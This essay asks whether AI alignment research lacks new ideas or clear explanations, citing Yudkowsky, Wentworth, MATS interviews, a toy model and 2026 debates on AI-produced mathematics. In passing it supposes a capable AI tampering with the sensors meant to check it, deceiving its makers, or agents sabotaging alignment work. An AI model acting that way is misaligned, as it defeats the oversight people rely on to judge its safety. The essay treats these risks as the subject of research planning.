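Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that alignment lacks the "Textbook From The Future" containing the simple solutions that work. He illustrates this shortage of ideas with an example from machine learning. Each unit in a neural network passes its result through a simple function before sending it on. For decades, most networks used an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which is fragile and carries training signals badly through many layers. Its replacement, ReLU, only turns negative numbers into zero, yet works much better. Yudkowsky argues that people will have to rely on the equivalent of sigmoids at the first critical attempt at alignment.

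No distiller can write that textbook, because nobody knows what belongs in it. But the example still offers some support for distillation, because Yudkowsky counts the time researchers took to test and popularise ReLU as part of the delay, along with the time they took to discover it.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, makes a similar case about existing plans. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point suddenly extend to many new areas, but that the training that made it safe will not extend with them. In *How Various Plans Miss The Hard Bits Of The Alignment Challenge*, he reviews a range of research proposals to explain why he thinks the field neglects this problem, though he finds some of them promising. If he is right, clearer accounts of most proposals would help more people understand plans that do not address the main difficulty, but they might also help people notice that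 omission sooner.

Wentworth moved towards this side of the debate. In December 2024, less than three years after his call for distillers, he wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of problems that might decide whether humanity survives, like a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

He explained this with hypothetical newcomers to the field. Alice spends a few months trying to get an AI to report what it knows, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for governance work. Bob spends the same months on having AIs debate each other. He produces some toy results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Over the years, the field fills up with people like Bob. Carol notices the hard part of Alice's problem, which is that a capable AI might tamper with the sensors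 people use to check on it. She sees no way to begin and turns back to something easier.

Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who he says tend to see a way into the hard problems. He has tried to train others and thinks nothing replaces years of technical study. He therefore sees a shortage of people capable of having the right ideas, which explanations could do little to fix. A very clear account of Alice's problem might have shown her in two weeks that she was getting nowhere, but it would not have helped her make progress.

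His argument also implies a problem for distillation, though he did not spell it out. An explainer is a tangible result that almost any diligent newcomer can produce, so the forces that keep Bob in the field would also favour people who explain its easier ideas. That fits with there being plenty of introductory alignment material but few good guides to the field's hardest theories.

Wentworth admitted most people in the field would reject his diagnosis, and he made little attempt to prove it. One LessWrong reviewer, who voted against the post in the site's annual review, said it got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of scholars in the MATS programme. The reviewer also thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a sensible preference for solvable problems. Another reviewer voted for the post and praised its account of flinching from hard problems, but thought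 researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity.

Researchers can also behave as though ideas were scarcer than they are. *The Feeling of Idea Scarcity* (Wentworth, 2022) describes a bright young person who has a first big idea and spends months pursuing it, although such ideas usually fail. A LessWrong contributor guessed that researchers waste about 10% of their time on ideas they would drop if they trusted themselves to find another. The contributor also thought that researchers don't look for fatal flaws enough, partly because finding them would be demoralising when there are so few ideas. Distillers sometimes find such flaws, so more distillation could lead originators to look for better ideas sooner.

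### What employers say they lack

In the winter and spring of 2024, the mentoring programme MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others, for between half an hour and two hours each, about what kinds of people alignment employers need. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorts researchers into three types. Connectors think up new approaches that link theory with experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each one. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are best at communicating and at managing people and projects.

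| Where | Most wanted | Next most wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Few organisations wanted Connectors, the people most likely to supply new ideas. One interviewee, asked whether another "big ideas" person would help, said the ideas would have to be really good, because many current "idea guys" did not have very good ones. Funders of independent researchers wanted more proposals on a few promising existing approaches and fewer speculative new agendas.

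The interviewee's remark is weaker evidence against the view that ideas are scarce than it first seems. Most small organisations exist to pursue one founder's idea, so they would not hire somebody with a different idea even if the field badly needed one. The remark also fits Yudkowsky's view quite well, since a field can have too many ideas and still lack a good one.

The interviews provide less evidence about distillers, because none of the three types is a distiller. Amplifiers come closest, but employers mostly wanted them to manage people and projects. yams and colleagues mention Wentworth's earlier division into theorists, experimentalists and "distillators", but use their own because they think it fits the available jobs and funding better. That is mild evidence that employers were not looking for full-time explainers. But employers might not ask for one even if they needed one, since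 much of the benefit of a public explanation goes to people outside the organisation.

In one passage that bears directly on distillation, yams and colleagues warn that Connectors who become attached to a theory without making it understandable to the rest of the field can face repeated rejection, which holds back their contribution and their development. To others, their lack of explanation looks like a lack of good ideas.

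MATS Research held 23 more interviews in the last quarter of 2025, including more people who work on policy. The main complaint had become a lack of senior people to supervise juniors. Organisations had money and many talented applicants, but each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so employers hired those who needed almost no supervision. Interviewees mentioned compute mainly as something that training programmes should offer their fellows. Around the same time, MATS's Ryan Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gains in field-building would come from finding more Amplifiers.

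Good written explanations could save mentors some time. A mentor with ten hours a week can take five juniors if each needs two hours. If a quarter of that time goes on explaining things a good guide could cover, the guide would make room for a sixth junior and nearly a seventh. The rest of a mentor's time is harder to replace. Interviewees thought the most important and elusive skill was research taste, the ability to pick promising projects and set priorities without constant guidance, and people seem to acquire it mostly by working alongside somebody who has it.

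In 2024 most of the technical organisations had little use for Connectors, the people with new ideas, but they expected Connectors to become more valuable by about 2027, as AI takes over the routine running of experiments. A member of the MATS team told a reader that nobody had formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up, but that the three types still seemed sound and the emphasis was shifting. MATS gathered and summarised these employers' impressions, and it has an interest in the result because it trains people for these jobs. The impressions are still the best evidence on what organisations would pay for.

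### A model with two stages

Suppose a field produces 100 new ideas a year, can digest 40, and cannot use an idea until someone has digested it. One more new idea would leave it with the same 40 usable ideas, while the capacity to digest one more would give it 41. If the field instead produced 40 ideas and could digest 100, new ideas would be scarcer, and another distiller would have nothing to do.

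If one person can either think up ten ideas a year or digest ten, a field with ten originators and four distillers produces 100 ideas a year but digests only 40. If three originators switched to distilling, the field would produce 70 ideas and digest them all. If a fourth switched, it would digest only 60, because the six remaining originators would produce only 60. A call for more distillers can therefore be right when somebody makes it and wrong a few years later because people answered it.

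This version treats all ideas as equally good. If only 5 in every 100 are valuable, it matters a great deal whether researchers can pick these out before digesting them. The table shows how many valuable ideas the field digests in a year if researchers cannot tell ideas apart, can sort them roughly with a quick skim, or can spot the valuable ones perfectly. The skim picks out 80% of the valuable ideas, but also 20% of the others.

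| Ideas and capacity | Cannot tell | Rough skim | Perfect judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ideas, capacity to digest 40 | 2 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 200 ideas, capacity to digest 40 | 2 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 100 ideas, capacity to digest 80 | 4 | 4.7 | 5 |

If researchers can't tell good ideas from bad ones, only extra digestion helps, and doubling it doubles the result. If they can judge ideas roughly by skimming them, extra ideas help much more than extra digestion, even though the field already has more ideas than it can digest. The advantage of extra ideas grows when a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. In that case, the best of 200 ideas may be nearly twice as good as the best of 100, whereas it would be barely better if quality varied only as much as people's heights do.

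Skimming also takes time, which limits the gain. If skimming an idea takes a twentieth of the effort of digesting one, the field with a capacity of 40 does best by skimming about 143 ideas and digesting all the promising ones, including between five and six that are valuable. More ideas would not help, because nobody would have time to look at them.

Under these assumptions, distillation matters most where people cannot judge an idea until they understand it. Alignment theory is often like this, as Habryka found when he evaluated Kosoy's grant. A new training method that improves scores on a trusted safety test is easier to judge without understanding it, since anyone can read the scores.

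The model leaves out two things that the debate depends on. If Olah and Carter are right, digesting ideas also produces new ones, so the two stages are not independent and distillers are worth more than the table suggests. And if none of the 100 ideas could work, as Yudkowsky fears, neither digesting them all nor producing another hundred of the same sort would add anything.

### Crowded fields

Large numbers of new papers may also make good ideas harder to notice. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when more papers appeared in a subject, citations went disproportionately to already well-known papers, and the list of most cited papers changed less. New papers were also less likely to become highly cited or to disrupt existing work.

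Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many papers fall back on well-known ones, and that a new idea struggles to build an audience when many others appear at the same time. This supports the view that attention is scarcer than ideas in a very large field. However, the study is observational, and citations measure attention rather than understanding. A subject's central works might also remain central because they are right.

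The finding is weak evidence about a field as small as alignment, where somebody can still look at most of a year's work, as Arb Research's team does for its yearly review. The review has about 800 links. If that number grew with the field, at about 20% a year, it would take about 14 years to reach 10,000. In the theoretical parts of alignment, which are smaller still, an idea is more likely to go unused because it is hard to understand than because it is hard to find. But alignment papers increasingly compete for attention with the rest of machine learning, which is already very crowded.

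### When AI produces the results

AI systems may change whether new or digested ideas are scarcer, and mathematics shows this earliest because they can now solve many of its major problems. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that 25 Fields Medal winners published a joint declaration on 11 September 2026, a week after AI settled one of the subject's biggest open questions. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

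The medallists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem led to a long process of talks, discussions and simplifications, which ideally ended in a textbook account that students could follow. AI companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or isolate the new methods. The medallists argued that AI-conceived ideas would never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians were willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject.

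The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) described the shortage more explicitly in a guest post for the same blog, *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*. He wrote that current AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions to people. Their proofs may contain important new ideas but are often cryptic, messy and full of needless calculation, and going through one carefully can be awful. Part of the unpleasantness is social, because mathematicians give less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even when the person polishing it understands it better. Cohn expects this to change, perhaps quickly.

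Cohn also gave an example from before AI. Shinichi Mochizuki published what he said was a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid, but other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, and it has had little of the effect a valid proof should have.

Cohn's argument also implies that distillers can reduce the effort understanding takes but can't eliminate it. He thinks nobody can understand a subject deeply by passively absorbing it, however good the teacher or book, because readers have to question ideas and rebuild them for themselves. A field with perfect explanations would still be short of time to study them.

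Other mathematicians disagreed with the declaration. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) described a spectrum from mathematicians who want understanding because it helps them solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. He did not want to suggest that either temperament was wrong.

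Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, made a more direct challenge in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argued that understanding has always been selective, since mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not fully digested, and that they can use a theorem a machine has proved and formally checked in the same way. In the other response, the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan agreed that understanding is the point but blamed mathematicians' own institutions. They had rewarded output for decades, he wrote, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming extremely efficient at producing it. He thought the medallists had wasted a chance to press for a different reward system.

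Nguyen's reply works because a computer can check a proof that nobody understands. Alignment has far fewer results that a computer can check. There is no proof checker for an argument that a powerful AI will not deceive its makers, so people who rely on such an argument without understanding it take a much greater risk.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) develops this concern for AI agents that do alignment research. Many alignment tasks lack clear criteria for success, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed, so agents' work would contain unnoticed errors even if no agent were trying to sabotage it. According to the paper, people could also combine correct studies into an overconfident judgement that a system is safe. A good review combines studies too, so the most dangerous mistake might happen during synthesis.

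Researchers who have looked at automation place the bottleneck in different parts of the work:

- In a post from August 2026, Anthropic describes progress on fixing models' alignment failures as limited by researchers' time to propose a method, run the experiment and check that the fix holds up elsewhere. Its automated researchers search the literature, train a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and try again to improve the score on a safety benchmark.
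- Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, considers technical execution the wrong thing to fund, because AI is rapidly taking it over. The scarce work is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which matter. He does not expect AI to replace human judgement there within 18 months.
- Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is fairly optimistic about automating experimental work, which resembles other sciences that face market pressure to solve the same difficulties of evaluation. He is more worried about conceptual work that resembles philosophy or forecasting, where people's own record of judging ideas is poor.
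- *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at ICML 2026, disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with AI's abilities. Some forecasters had relied on it to predict that most alignment work would happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

These views fit the table above. Where a benchmark can quickly pick out good methods, as in Anthropic's experiments, more ideas help even if nobody reads most of them. At 30 minutes a run, one chip could test up to 48 methods a day. Understanding all of them at an hour each would take one person six working days, but that person may only need to understand the best one or two. Where there is no reliable benchmark, people have to understand the work before they can trust it, so digestion limits how fast the field can move. Somebody also has to do the conceptual work of deciding whether a benchmark measures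 the right thing.

One reply is that AI can also explain results. It can already draft surveys in large numbers, and the clumsiness Cohn describes in its proofs may be temporary. Suppose AI raised the field's output from 100 ideas a year to 1,000 and explained every one well, but researchers had time to study only 60 explanations a year. The field would go from 40 usable ideas to 60, and would then be limited by researchers' reading time. Distillers would have less to write, but somebody would still have to decide which 60 explanations to read. Deciding well requires the research taste that MATS's interviewees found scarce.

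Early attempts to help those readers have had mixed results at best, though this is based on one person's experience. In the LessWrong discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one participant expected human researchers to become the bottleneck once agents could do much of the experimental work. The participant had built prototypes of an interface to help people understand what agents had done, but had not found a useful version.

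AI agents may also read the literature themselves, as Anthropic's already do, which would reduce the need for people to digest it. Distillation for people would then matter mainly for decisions that people have to make, such as whether a system is safe enough to release. That would require fewer explanations than a field of human researchers needs, but a mistake in one could do far more harm.

### Observations that would decide between these views

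The progress of the people who understand a theory best is one sign of whether it needs new ideas or better explanations. If its originator and close collaborators have been stuck for years, it needs a new idea. If they are making steady progress but nobody else can join in, digestion is the likelier obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares know the alignment literature well and still see no workable plan, which is some evidence for a shortage of ideas, though their critics would say they underrate other people's plans.

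Counting rediscoveries would help too. If alignment researchers often spend months reaching conclusions that were already published, the field is failing to use ideas it has. Reviewers for the Alignment Journal could record how often this happens in submissions. They would need to separate ideas the author could not find from ideas the author found but could not understand, because only the second problem calls for a distiller.

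A survey could ask senior researchers to list promising ideas that they understand but have nobody to work on. Long lists would suggest that the field lacks mentors and engineers. If the lists were short and outside readers still found the researchers' work baffling, both ideas and explanations would be scarce. MATS could add this question to its next interviews. It could also ask employers whether they would rather hire a distiller or another engineer for the same salary, a comparison its published findings don't cover.

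Funders could also run an experiment like the one on Wikipedia's chemistry articles. They might choose 40 neglected ideas, pay for good explanations of a random 20, and count how many researchers outside the original teams build on each idea over the next two years. Forty ideas are too few to detect a small effect. But if digestion is the bottleneck, the effect should be large, so finding no difference would be strong evidence that it isn't.

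A rougher version of this experiment has already begun, because anyone can now ask an AI model to explain a difficult alignment post and answer follow-up questions. If outsiders stayed away from the hardest theories in 2022 because they didn't understand them, more should be working on those theories now, at least where the AI's explanations are accurate. If the same few people are still working on them several years from now, somebody should ask the outsiders who read the explanations why they went no further.
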